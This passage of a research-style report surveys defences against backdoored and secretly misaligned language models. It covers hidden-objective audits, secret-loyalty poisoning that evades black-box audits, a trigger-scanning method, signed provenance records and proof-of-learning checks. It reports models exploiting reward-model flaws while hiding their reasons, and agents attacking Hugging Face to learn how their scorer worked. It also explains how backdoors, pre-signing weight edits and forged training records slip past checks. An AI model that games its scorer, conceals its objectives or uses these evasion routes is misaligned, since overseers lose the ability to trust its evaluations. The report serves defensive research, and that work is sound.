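Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a test of whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. One group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The researchers then trained Claude to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide its reasons.

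The model also exploited the other five flaws, although nobody had trained it to. The researchers took this as strong evidence that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

Four teams investigated the model. Three could study its weights and a representative sample of its training data, as a developer's own staff could, and all three worked out the objective. The fastest needed one researcher for 90 minutes. The fourth team could only send the model queries, and it failed to find the objective.

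Ordinary conversation was enough to show that the model behaved oddly. For instance, it put chocolate in sushi and explained that this added depth of flavour. But the successful teams identified the cause only after they found the small part of the training data that described the flaws. The fastest team found it by examining the model's internal features, though Anthropic later showed that simply searching the training data for text about unwanted AI behaviour would have worked equally well.

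The exercise was easier than a real investigation in one important way, because a few documents explained the whole problem. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in the full paper of the same title, say this may have made it unrealistically easy for teams with data access. They also say that deliberately training the model to hide its objective may be unrealistic. The exercise gives no false-alarm rate because every team investigated the same compromised model. A fair test of an auditing team would include some sound models and count how often the team wrongly judged them compromised.

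### The secret-loyalty study

Lamerton and Roger (2026) did include sound models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views who wanted to take drastic action that would help this politician, and otherwise behaved as normal assistants. This loyalty is much narrower than the general kind in the first section, and it is partly a backdoor because it activates only under a specific condition.

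The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of conversations designed to activate it. They showed it in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians, and in at most 2.5% of conversations about the target politician without the extreme intent.

The auditors could talk to the models but not inspect their weights. Lamerton and Roger gave the auditors different amounts of information and tried five scripted techniques, such as asking directly about loyalties or writing the start of a confession for the model to complete. They also used Petri, an open-source AI agent that runs audits on its own. The results for the three main models were as follows.

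| What the auditor knew | Scripted techniques | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| What activates the loyalty | 0% | No loyal behaviour |
| Which politician it favours | 0–17%, depending on technique and model | Little different from untrained models |
| Both the politician and the activation condition | 18% for the 7B model | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits |

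The scripted techniques produced no false alarms on the untrained models after a human check. But when Petri was given both the politician's identity and the activation condition, it got loyal-looking responses from the untrained 1.5B model in 70% of audits, compared with 40% for the trained version. Small models sometimes go along with extreme requests even without loyalty training, so an auditor who saw only the trained model's responses could easily mistake a weak safeguard for a loyalty, or the reverse.

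Each scripted result comes from only 30 responses, three for each of 10 prompts. Even if all 30 were independent, a result of 0% would be compatible with a true detection rate of nearly 10%. Petri also often failed to activate the loyalty even when it had all the relevant information, so the low detection rates partly reflect an attack that didn't work very reliably. Lamerton and Roger think a better-resourced attacker could fix this, which would make the loyalty more dangerous but might also make it easier to find.

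The main models had trained mostly on poisoned data. To see whether dilution mattered, Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7B models on mixtures with less poison and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 conversations from each mixture for how concerning they were.

| Share of data that was poisoned | Loyalty activated | Highest scripted detection rate when auditors knew the politician | Poisoned conversations among those with the top concern rating |
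|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0% | 1 of 3 |

Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data by adding more harmless examples while keeping the number of poisoned ones roughly constant. This did little to weaken the attack, but it doesn't show that an attacker needs fewer poisoned examples.

Checking the data worked better than questioning the model, and a single correct flag can be enough to start an investigation. But rarer poison would be much harder to find. Haiku gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, a false-alarm rate of roughly 2%. If only one conversation in 10,000 were poisoned, a monitor with that rate would flag about 200 harmless ones, and judging from these samples, it would have less than an even chance of flagging the poisoned one. Rare poison still matters because a few hundred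 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a four-step scanner that searches for a backdoor's trigger without prior information about the trigger or its effect. It uses two properties of backdoored models: they often memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, and they process the trigger differently from ordinary text.

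1. *Get the model to reveal training examples.* The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words. Backdoored models often respond by writing out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. *Find repeated strings.* It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that keep recurring, a technique that biologists use on DNA sequences.
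3. *Score the candidates.* It puts each candidate x in front of several ordinary prompts p and calculates a score, where lower means more suspicious.
4. *Try the best ones.* It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

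The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part. L_attn measures how much the model attends to the candidate trigger while processing the rest of the prompt. This is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the other text. L_ent measures the output's unpredictability, which falls sharply when a trigger forces a fixed response. L_div measures how likely the model is to still give its normal answer.

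The search is easier than the calculation with eight-letter strings suggests, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In one model with 270 million parameters, a single token of the trigger worked about half the time. If a backdoor with an eight-letter trigger responded to any string with the right first four letters, a million random tests would have about an 89% chance of activating it. However, the models varied a lot in how they responded to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore strings that are close to the trigger but don't match it exactly.

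The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output, about 88%. It also found 5 of 6 backdoors that made a model write insecure code, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a fixed-output backdoor, either the second step failed to isolate the trigger or the third step did not rank it in the top ten.

These are good results for a method that needs no extra training and no examples of the trigger. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of no false alarms among them would be about 5%. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that two earlier detection methods did worse on their models than the papers introducing those methods had claimed, and their own scanner could also do worse when other people test it.

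### Backdoors outside the scanner's reach

The largest model in the Microsoft tests had 14 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and a model might memorise poisoned examples less clearly if they were scattered through trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

The scanner needs the weights, so a customer who reaches a model only through the developer's servers can't use it. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. The last step also needs a measure of the bad behaviour being looked for. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and would need a new one for something like a secret loyalty.

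Triggers that depend on meaning are especially hard to find because they may have no repeated string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test with a backdoor that activates when a user seems obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 pieces of text without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. They didn't run Microsoft's complete scanner, but the result casts doubt on its first step for triggers of this kind. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the investigator already knew the harmful action and tried to reconstruct the situation that triggers it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

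Triggers with more parts are also harder to recover. Kaneko used an older search method on backdoors that activate only when every string in a set is present. When the set had one or two strings, the search provided examples as useful as the attacker's own. With ten strings, most runs failed to recover the rule accurately, even with 10,000 examples.

Detecting that something is wrong with a model is easier than finding out what. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares a range of methods on a benchmark that includes a backdoor built to evade detection. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches for the backdoor tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards without any backdoor. A flag is still useful without an explanation, because the developer can delay the release and investigate the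 training data.

### Leaked answers and faulty scorers

A compromised or badly designed test can mislead the people at the release gate even when the model itself is sound. The simplest problem is that the model has already seen the answers. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions by itself but has memorised the answers to a random 20% of them, it will score

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%

Test questions can end up in the training data without an attack, since a developer can collect a published benchmark along with other web pages. In a test of dangerous abilities, this tends to make the model look more capable than it is, which errs on the side of caution. In a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, it can make the model look safer than it is, because the model may have learned to refuse those exact requests while still answering similar ones.

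Scorers make mistakes too. Lamerton and Roger used a language model to judge whether their scripted audits had exposed the loyalty, then checked every positive result by hand. Only 71 of 106 were correct, even though they had warned the judge that models under questioning often invent secret objectives. Checking only the positive results also can't reveal loyalties that the judge missed.

Random scoring errors partly average out over many tests, but errors that a model has learned to exploit do not. The model in Anthropic's auditing exercise also exploited new flaws after reading about them in a news article in its prompt. If this holds for other models trained to get high scores, a public description of a scorer's weaknesses could raise their scores without further training. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, in which case its results are a poor guide to its behaviour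 in use.

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation of their cyber abilities, which shows how far a model may go to influence its score. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Keeping the answers secret would therefore not have been enough to protect the evaluation. The developer also has to keep the scorer out of the model's reach, and should discard the affected scores if that separation fails, because they may no longer measure the ability being tested.

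## Signed records that tie a model to its pipeline

Tests can miss a well-hidden backdoor, so a developer also needs evidence about where a model came from. Signed records provide some of that evidence. They can show that the served model is the one the developer tested, and they make the model's build history harder to falsify. They help much less against bad inputs, such as a poisoned dataset.

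### How a signed record works

Suppose a developer has just finished a training run. A system of signed records would work roughly as follows.

1. *Compute digests.* Software computes a digest of each dataset, the training code, the software environment and the finished weights.
2. *Write a statement.* It lists the digests in a statement to the effect that this code, run on this data in this environment, produced these weights.
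3. *Sign the statement.* It uses a secret key to add a digital signature, which makes the statement an attestation.
4. *Log the attestation.* It adds the attestation to a log, which can be public or internal. Nobody can change an old entry in the log without leaving a trace.
5. *Verify it.* Before the model moves to the next stage, other software checks the signature, recomputes the digests from the files it has, and compares them with the signed ones.

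In symbols, let H be the function that computes a digest, f₁ to fₙ the files, and k the secret key. The signer computes

hᵢ = H(fᵢ) for each file, and s = Sign(k, m)

where m is the statement that contains the digests. The verifier accepts the files only if s is a valid signature on m and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file. SHA-256, a common choice for H, gives a digest of 256 bits, so a changed file has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching the original digest.

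A model is usually a folder of files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signature over a manifest, which lists the digest of every file. If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine the weights from one version with the configuration from another, and every file would still pass verification. The verifier should also reject files that the manifest doesn't list, since an extra file could contain malicious code.

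The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim that a developer can sign. An integrity claim gives a model's digest. A provenance claim adds the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim states a property of the model, such as a benchmark score.

Property claims are especially useful at a release gate. If the signed test results include the digest of the tested weights, the gate can automatically reject results from an earlier snapshot. Compression complicates this because quantised weights have a different digest from the original checkpoint. The developer needs another attestation for the compression step that records the checkpoint's digest as the input and the compressed file's digest as the output. Someone must still decide whether the checkpoint's scores apply to the compressed model.

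Whoever receives the model has to decide whether to trust the person, organisation or system that made each claim. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that users can withdraw their trust from anyone who turns out to have made a false claim. This gives companies a reason to be honest, but it does little about undetected tampering.

### What in-toto, Sigstore and SLSA add

An attestation may cover only one of the many steps a model goes through. The open-source framework in-toto connects the records of these steps. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that a pipeline's owner can use in-toto to specify who may carry out each step and in what order. For example, a developer could require the training cluster to read exactly the file that the data team's filter produced. If someone skipped the filter, the check would fail even if every remaining signature was valid.

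Sigstore provides signing credentials and a public log. If a company signs everything with one long-lived key, anyone who steals it can sign malicious files in the company's name. Sigstore can instead issue a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to an identity, such as a login account. Account owners can search the log for signatures they didn't make, which makes misuse easier to notice. However, anyone who takes over an account can sign files until the owner notices.

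The log is a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of entries in pairs, then combines the results the same way until a single digest remains. Changing any old entry changes that final digest. The log also makes it harder for a developer to sign conflicting statements about a model and show them to different people. If verifiers accept only attestations in the log, both statements have to be there, where others can find them.

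Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for protecting software from tampering. SLSA's *Build* describes four levels of protection for the process that turns source code into a finished program.

| Level | Requirement | Difficulty of forging the record |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | No record to forge |
| L1 | A record of how the developer built the software, possibly unsigned | Trivial |
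| L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Needs a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from steps that users define | Beyond most attackers |

On a training platform at L3, the training code would have no access to the signing key. An engineer could still write a script that planted a backdoor, but couldn't easily forge the record of which script ran. Reviewers would have to find the backdoor in the script.

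SLSA version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a source track that covers how people write, review and manage source code (SLSA, 2025). A planned build environment track would help detect tampering with the core components of the system that runs the build.

These levels come from ordinary software, where the source code largely determines what the finished program does. A model's behaviour depends at least as much on its data as on its code. A training run could satisfy L3 while using a dataset that nobody had examined.

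A bill of materials is a structured list of what went into a product. A software bill of materials mainly lists libraries and other components, and an AI bill of materials adds datasets, earlier models and details of training. If someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, a developer with good bills of materials can quickly look up every model that used it.

Many developers instead publish a model card, which describes a model and its intended uses. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers write these cards by hand, so readers can't be sure they are complete or accurate. A hand-written bill of materials would have the same problem, even if it were signed. Adoption is another obstacle. The paper cites a survey in which only about half of respondents were familiar with software bills of materials, which are older and simpler than the AI kind.

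### A promotion gate for models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using such records to decide which models, datasets and software packages may enter a trusted environment, a check it calls a promotion gate. A developer could put this gate before training, fine-tuning or deployment, so it would also protect the pipeline from files that other people made.

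Each model would ideally arrive with two sets of claims. Six training claims describe how someone produced it:

- the versions of the datasets and how the developer sampled from them
- the training scripts, their settings and their exact revision
- the software libraries and environment
- the main training parameters, such as the learning rate and random seeds
- the type of chip, with its drivers and tools
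- the start and end times of the run, with digests of its logs and outputs

Six release claims describe what the model contains and how to use it safely:

- its name, version and digest
- its file format
- whether it includes code of its own
- the results of scans for malicious code
- a summary of basic tests
- the permissions it needs, such as network access

Some model file formats, including Python's pickle, can run code as soon as a program loads the model, so the gate can refuse them. It then verifies any signatures and attestations and scans the files for malicious code. It can also use reports from tools that monitor a program while it runs.

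The gate can allow the file, block it, or quarantine it for a person to examine, and it records the evidence in every case. Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads an unsigned checkpoint from a public site, in a format that allows code to run during loading. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and lists possible remedies, such as repackaging it in a safer format. If the organisation also loads the checkpoint in a sandbox and the checkpoint tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

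Quarantine makes the proposal more practical, because many public models lack full records and a team that needed one would probably bypass a gate that blocked them all. But staff who see many harmless files in quarantine may start approving them without much thought. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often organisations make exceptions to the rules, which should give some idea of how serious this problem is.

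*Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper with an evaluation plan but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files from Hugging Face and deliberately backdoored checkpoints. They will measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100%, so coverage will mean little without the false-alarm rate, which they also plan to measure. They acknowledge that subtle backdoors may need separate tests of the model's behaviour.

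### Atlas, AIBoMGen and NVIDIA's model signing

Atlas is an Intel prototype for developers who rent computers from a cloud company they don't fully trust. It runs the pipeline in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from other software, including the cloud company's. The hardware also measures the software inside, so an outsider can check what is running.

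Atlas hashes the inputs and outputs of each stage and signs the hashes with a key generated inside the isolated environment. Each new attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs, forming a chain back to the original data. Atlas stores the attestations in a modified version of Sigstore's log. The attestation format comes from C2PA, a coalition that developed it to trace photographs and videos. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends the same framework for detecting changes to datasets, software and models.

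In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8%, which would lengthen a 90-day run by about a week at most. But Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning BERT, an early and fairly small language model, and a search-ranking model. The base models had about 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They list better support for distributed training, which every frontier developer needs, as future work.

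Atlas protects data moving between the main processor and the GPUs (the chips that handle most of the arithmetic in training), but support for attesting the GPUs themselves was limited. Atlas's users must trust the hardware, the log's operator and whoever verifies the attestations. Spoczynski and colleagues leave out physical attacks and attacks that extract secrets from signals such as timing.

AIBoMGen doesn't need special hardware because it gives users far less freedom. They upload a dataset, a model and some settings, and the platform trains the model using a fixed workflow. They can't run their own code, so they can't interfere with the software that records what happened. The platform signs an AI bill of materials for every job.

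In tests by Vandendriessche and colleagues, producing this record took about 0.4 seconds, however long the training lasted. That added about 3% to the shortest jobs, which averaged 13 seconds of training, and less than 0.2% to the longest, which averaged 231 seconds. The tests ran on one machine with a consumer graphics card, so they are weak evidence of how much time the record would add for a model that trains on trillions of tokens.

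The fixed workflow is a bigger obstacle for frontier developers. AIBoMGen supports only classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers) with the TensorFlow library. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own low-level routines and changed the training method partway through runs, and AIBoMGen's operator would have to approve and add each such change.

AIBoMGen's users must trust the platform and the single key that signs every record. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding digests of the platform's code to the records, which would make unauthorised changes to the code easier to detect. They also say that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would go undetected, because the platform doesn't check the data's quality or the intent behind it.

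NVIDIA's system does less but is in commercial use. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It uses the OpenSSF Model Signing format. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), by engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, describes the format. The signature covers a manifest of all the model's files and works with ordinary keys or Sigstore.

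NVIDIA signs a model just before publishing it, so the signature doesn't cover anything that happened earlier. For example, NVIDIA signed a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but it doesn't show what data Meta used.

NVIDIA's instructions also have users download the public certificate from the same service that hosts the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check would still succeed for a first-time user. Someone who already had the genuine certificate would notice the difference.

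| System | Scale | Reported overhead | Main things left to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Prototype, with base models of about 2 billion parameters | Under 8% of training time | Hardware, the log's operator, verifiers and GPUs |
| AIBoMGen | Prototype, with small jobs on one machine | About 0.4 seconds per job | The platform, its signing key and the data |
| NVIDIA's model signing | All models NVIDIA publishes in NGC | No figures | Everything before the signature |

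### The cost of checking large models

Software has to read a whole file to check its digest. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that this can take several minutes for a 100 GB model on an ordinary processor. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up at least 800 GB even if it stored every weight in 4 bits, so one check might take half an hour. That is trivial compared with training time, but inconvenient for a server that has to start quickly when demand rises.

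They also estimate that checking 10,000 versions of a model, averaging 50 GB each, would take 50 to 100 hours if done one at a time. A hundred machines sharing the work could finish in about an hour. Checking a single model can also be sped up, because the manifest can hold separate digests for parts of a large file, which software can compute in parallel.

A harder problem is the gap between checking a model and using it. A server usually computes the digest on its main processor and then copies the weights to its GPUs. An attacker with access to GPU memory could change the weights after the check, and the file on disk would still match its signed digest. Spoczynski and Melara propose computing digests on the GPUs, which would be faster and would narrow this gap. However, they say hardware proof that the check ran correctly must wait for a future Intel technology. Until then, someone who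 controls the server could falsify the result.

### What frontier developers have disclosed

NVIDIA is the only adopter that the Coalition for Secure AI describes in detail, and NVIDIA signs models that other people download. Several frontier developers have supported the standards. Google (2023) urged makers of machine-learning models to use SLSA and Sigstore. Employees of Meta and Microsoft contributed to OpenSSF Model Signing, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs the coalition's technical steering committee. Microsoft has also said that language models need integrity protections from development to deployment.

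These are recommendations and contributions to shared standards, so they don't show what a company does with its own unreleased checkpoints. A developer might sign every stage of its pipeline without disclosing it, or promote signing while its own records are incomplete.

Users of a closed model never receive its files, so they can't settle the question by checking a signature. The developer would have to publish a description of its system or let an auditor inspect it. A useful disclosure would specify which stages the developer signs, whether the release gate rejects a model with a missing record, and who can override that decision.

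### One edit, before and after signing

Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos demonstrated a backdoor that required changing only ten neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that the model worked normally on a programming task for three turns, then, after a connection error, instructed the computer to download and run an outside script. *Concept-ROT*, an earlier paper, had also shown that changing a small set of weights could plant hidden behaviour, including behaviour more complex than a fixed response to a single word.

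Suppose an insider at an AI company makes an edit like this to a finished model after the company's system has signed the weights. When the release gate recomputes the digest, it won't match the signed one, and the gate will block the model. Even an edit to a single neuron would change the digest.

Now suppose the insider makes the same edit on Monday, an hour before signing. The system computes the digest of the edited weights and signs it. The company tests the edited model, which behaves normally because no test contains the trigger. The company then serves the same file, so every digest matches and every signature is valid.

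The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a file as soon as possible after the system creates it, and sees value in another attestation at publication. If the company signs the model's digest when training ends and compares it with the digest at publication, it will detect any edit in between. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends signing during training and verifying the signature at every later use.

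Early signing still doesn't help if the training program saves altered weights. TechRadar notes that comparing an edited model with the original can reveal even tiny changes, but here the company has no unaltered original. It could compare the weights with the previous checkpoint, but ordinary training also changes weights between checkpoints, so the edit might not stand out. To detect the edit, the company might have to repeat the last part of training or obtain proof that the recorded computation took place.

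Data poisoning leads to a similar result. Suppose a contractor adds 300 poisoned documents to a dataset before the company computes its digest. The training program reads exactly the dataset in the record, so the attestation is accurate and the signatures are all valid, but the resulting model has a backdoor.

| Compromise | Do the digests match? | Outcome at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the weights after signing | No | Blocked |
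| Someone edits the weights before signing | Yes | Passes |
| Someone poisons the dataset after the company signs its digest | No, if the system checks the data before training | Blocked |
| Someone poisons the dataset before the company computes its digest | Yes | Passes |

The records are still useful in the cases that pass. If an investigator later finds the 300 documents, the company can identify every model trained on that version of the dataset, provided its records are complete. It can also see who signed for the data and when, which narrows the search for the person responsible.

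A valid signature proves who stated what about which bytes, as long as nobody else had access to the signing key. It doesn't prove that the statement is true. An engineer might type in a dataset's name from memory after a training run, while a well-protected platform might compute the dataset's digest as the training program reads it. Both records can have valid signatures, but the platform's is much better evidence of what the model trained on.

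## Repeating or proving the training computation

To catch an insider who edits a model before the company signs it, the company has to check the training computation itself. It can repeat some of the training and compare the results, train on hardware that signs a record of what ran, or produce a mathematical proof that the training followed the recorded recipe. Researchers have demonstrated versions of all three on small models or fine-tuning, but not on a complete frontier training run.

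### Checking random segments

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) set out the basic method of checking training by repeating parts of it. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to catch faulty or dishonestly operated machines in a shared training run, but the method can also test whether a company's own training record is true. Each training step depends only on the current state of the model, the next batch of data and the settings, so a verifier can load a checkpoint from the middle of a run and repeat only the steps up to the next one.

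At a release gate, the procedure would look like this.

1. *Commit to the plan.* Before training, the developer logs digests of the dataset, the code and the settings, along with the random seeds that fix the starting weights and the order of the data.
2. *Commit to the checkpoints.* During training, software saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and logs its digest immediately. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
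3. *Choose segments.* After training, the verifier picks k segments at random.
4. *Recompute.* For each one, the verifier loads the checkpoint at the start and repeats the recorded steps on the recorded data.
5. *Compare.* The verifier accepts the segment if its own result, W′, is close enough to the logged checkpoint, W:

‖W′ − W‖ < δ

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights, and δ is the tolerance. The random choice has to come last, because a trainer who knew in advance which segments would be chosen could run those honestly and tamper with the others.

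If a fraction f of the segments is false, the chance that k checks include at least one of them is about

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

The table gives the result for a run with 10,000 segments and 100 checks.

| False segments | Chance of checking at least one |
|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 99.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 63% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 10% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 1% |

Checking 100 segments of a training run will almost certainly expose someone who claims a run that never happened, because they have to fake most of it. But an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor may need to alter only one segment. If the verifier repeats k of the N segments, the chance of checking the altered one is k/N, so a 95% chance of catching the attacker requires repeating 95% of the training. More frequent checkpoints don't help, because each segment takes less computation to repeat but there are more segments to check.

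The gate should always repeat the last segment of training, because an edit to the finished weights, such as one made an hour before signing, shows up there as a mismatch. The developer then doesn't have to rely on chance to catch this kind of attack. The insider's best response would be to edit an earlier checkpoint before its digest enters the log, but the rest of the training might then weaken the planted behaviour.

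Storage is also a problem. At 16 bits per weight, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights takes 3.2 terabytes, so 10,000 checkpoints would take 32 petabytes. This total excludes the extra numbers that the training program keeps to calculate each adjustment, which the verifier also needs.

### Why two honest runs differ

The procedure needs a tolerance because honestly repeating the same training usually gives slightly different weights. The weights differ because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition, a problem that DeepSeek's routines avoid. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two answers when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but the same rounding affects the last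 few.

A GPU splits a large sum among thousands of parallel threads. The split depends on the number and size of the GPU's computing units, and the order in which partial results arrive can depend on how long each thread waits for memory. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version and random seed. Repeated runs on one type gave identical results, but results from different types differed more as training went on.

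A tight tolerance would reject some honest runs, but loosening it makes forgery easier. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the comparison reduces a large set of weights to a single distance, so several different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance.

### Forged training records

Jia and several of the same researchers later attacked their own method in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). The paper first examines a forgery by Zhang and colleagues, in which the forger has a stolen model but no training record. The forger invents a starting point and places false checkpoints along a straight line from there to the stolen weights, with each gap far smaller than the tolerance. They then adjust the training data so that training on it barely moves the weights. When the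 verifier repeats a segment, the weights stay almost where they were, which is close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

Fang and colleagues made this forgery work with 100 steps between checkpoints and a tolerance of 10%, but their attempt failed when they made both settings about ten times smaller. A verifier who chooses the settings can therefore stop it.

Their own attacks worked across different settings and took a fraction as much computation. They found that a forger can choose data or settings so that the verifier's update points in a different direction from the recorded one but still lands within the tolerance. They also found a weakness in the original method's shortcut of checking only the largest updates, which assumes that forgeries contain big jumps. A forger who knows this can include enough large, valid updates to use up the checks the verifier can run, and keep the false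 ones small. Choosing updates at random prevents this, but again leaves the verifier with poor odds of finding a single false segment.

Fang and colleagues also proposed a tolerance that shrinks when the update is small. It stopped every attack known at the time, but they could not prove that it would stop future ones. They think a provably secure version requires a better theory of how deep learning models train.

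These forgers want to save money, but an insider at an AI company has a different aim. The insider can let the company pay for the real training run and then make one small change. The tolerance may help the insider more than it helps the forgers, because a tolerance wide enough to cover rounding differences across a whole model might also cover the ten-neuron edit from the previous section.

Comparing how well models perform, instead of comparing their weights, can miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model can have a very low error on ordinary inputs. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes a method from 2021 that such a model could pass, in which a verifier with little computing power tests whether a model's error is close to the lowest achievable.

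### Verifying the training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, consider a developer that lies about its training data and may spend more on the lie than it spent on the training. They fix the random seed using the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H computes a digest, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins strings, and r is a 32-bit number that the developer picks. A public algorithm turns s into the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to find a second dataset that also fits the recorded checkpoints. It also stops the developer from designing an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, since nobody knows in advance what the weights will be when that example comes up.

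The fixed seed should also block the strongest backdoor from Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, in which the attacker uses the right data but tampers with the random numbers at the start. Jia and colleagues check starting weights with a statistical test, but the theorem, which covers only very simple networks, implies that no efficient test would detect the tampering. A verifier who can recalculate the random numbers from the seed doesn't need such a test. The attacker could still try different values of r, but there are only about 4 billion of them.

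Choi and colleagues' second tool relies on memorisation. A model predicts text that it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

where loss is the model's prediction error. On average, M is highest at the checkpoint right after the segment that contained the example, then fades. A verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint came from its claimed data just by running the model, which is cheaper than training it. A sample of 1% of the data was enough in most of the experiments.

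The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 8.8 billion tokens over 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also confirmed the memorisation effect on published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open models. The GPT-2 experiments covered four ways to falsify a record.

| Falsified record | What exposed it |
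|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No memorisation of the claimed data |
| Leaving out some of the claimed data | Weaker memorisation than in an honest segment |
| Secretly adding data to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, then a mismatch when the verifier repeated the segment |

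The memorisation test can't detect secret additions because the verifier doesn't know which text to test. The experiment also used large additions, either 50% more data from the same source or 5% more from a different one. Choi and colleagues say their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect backdoors from small additions or slight edits to the weights. It could therefore miss a few hundred poisoned documents.

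The new tests add only about 1.3% to the cost of training. If training is divided into 18 segments, repeating each one adds another 5.6%. The verifier also needs access to the data, the weights and suitable hardware. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training text during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data beforehand. For a model like DeepSeek-V4, that excludes the stage in which the specialists learn much of their behaviour.

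### Exact replication

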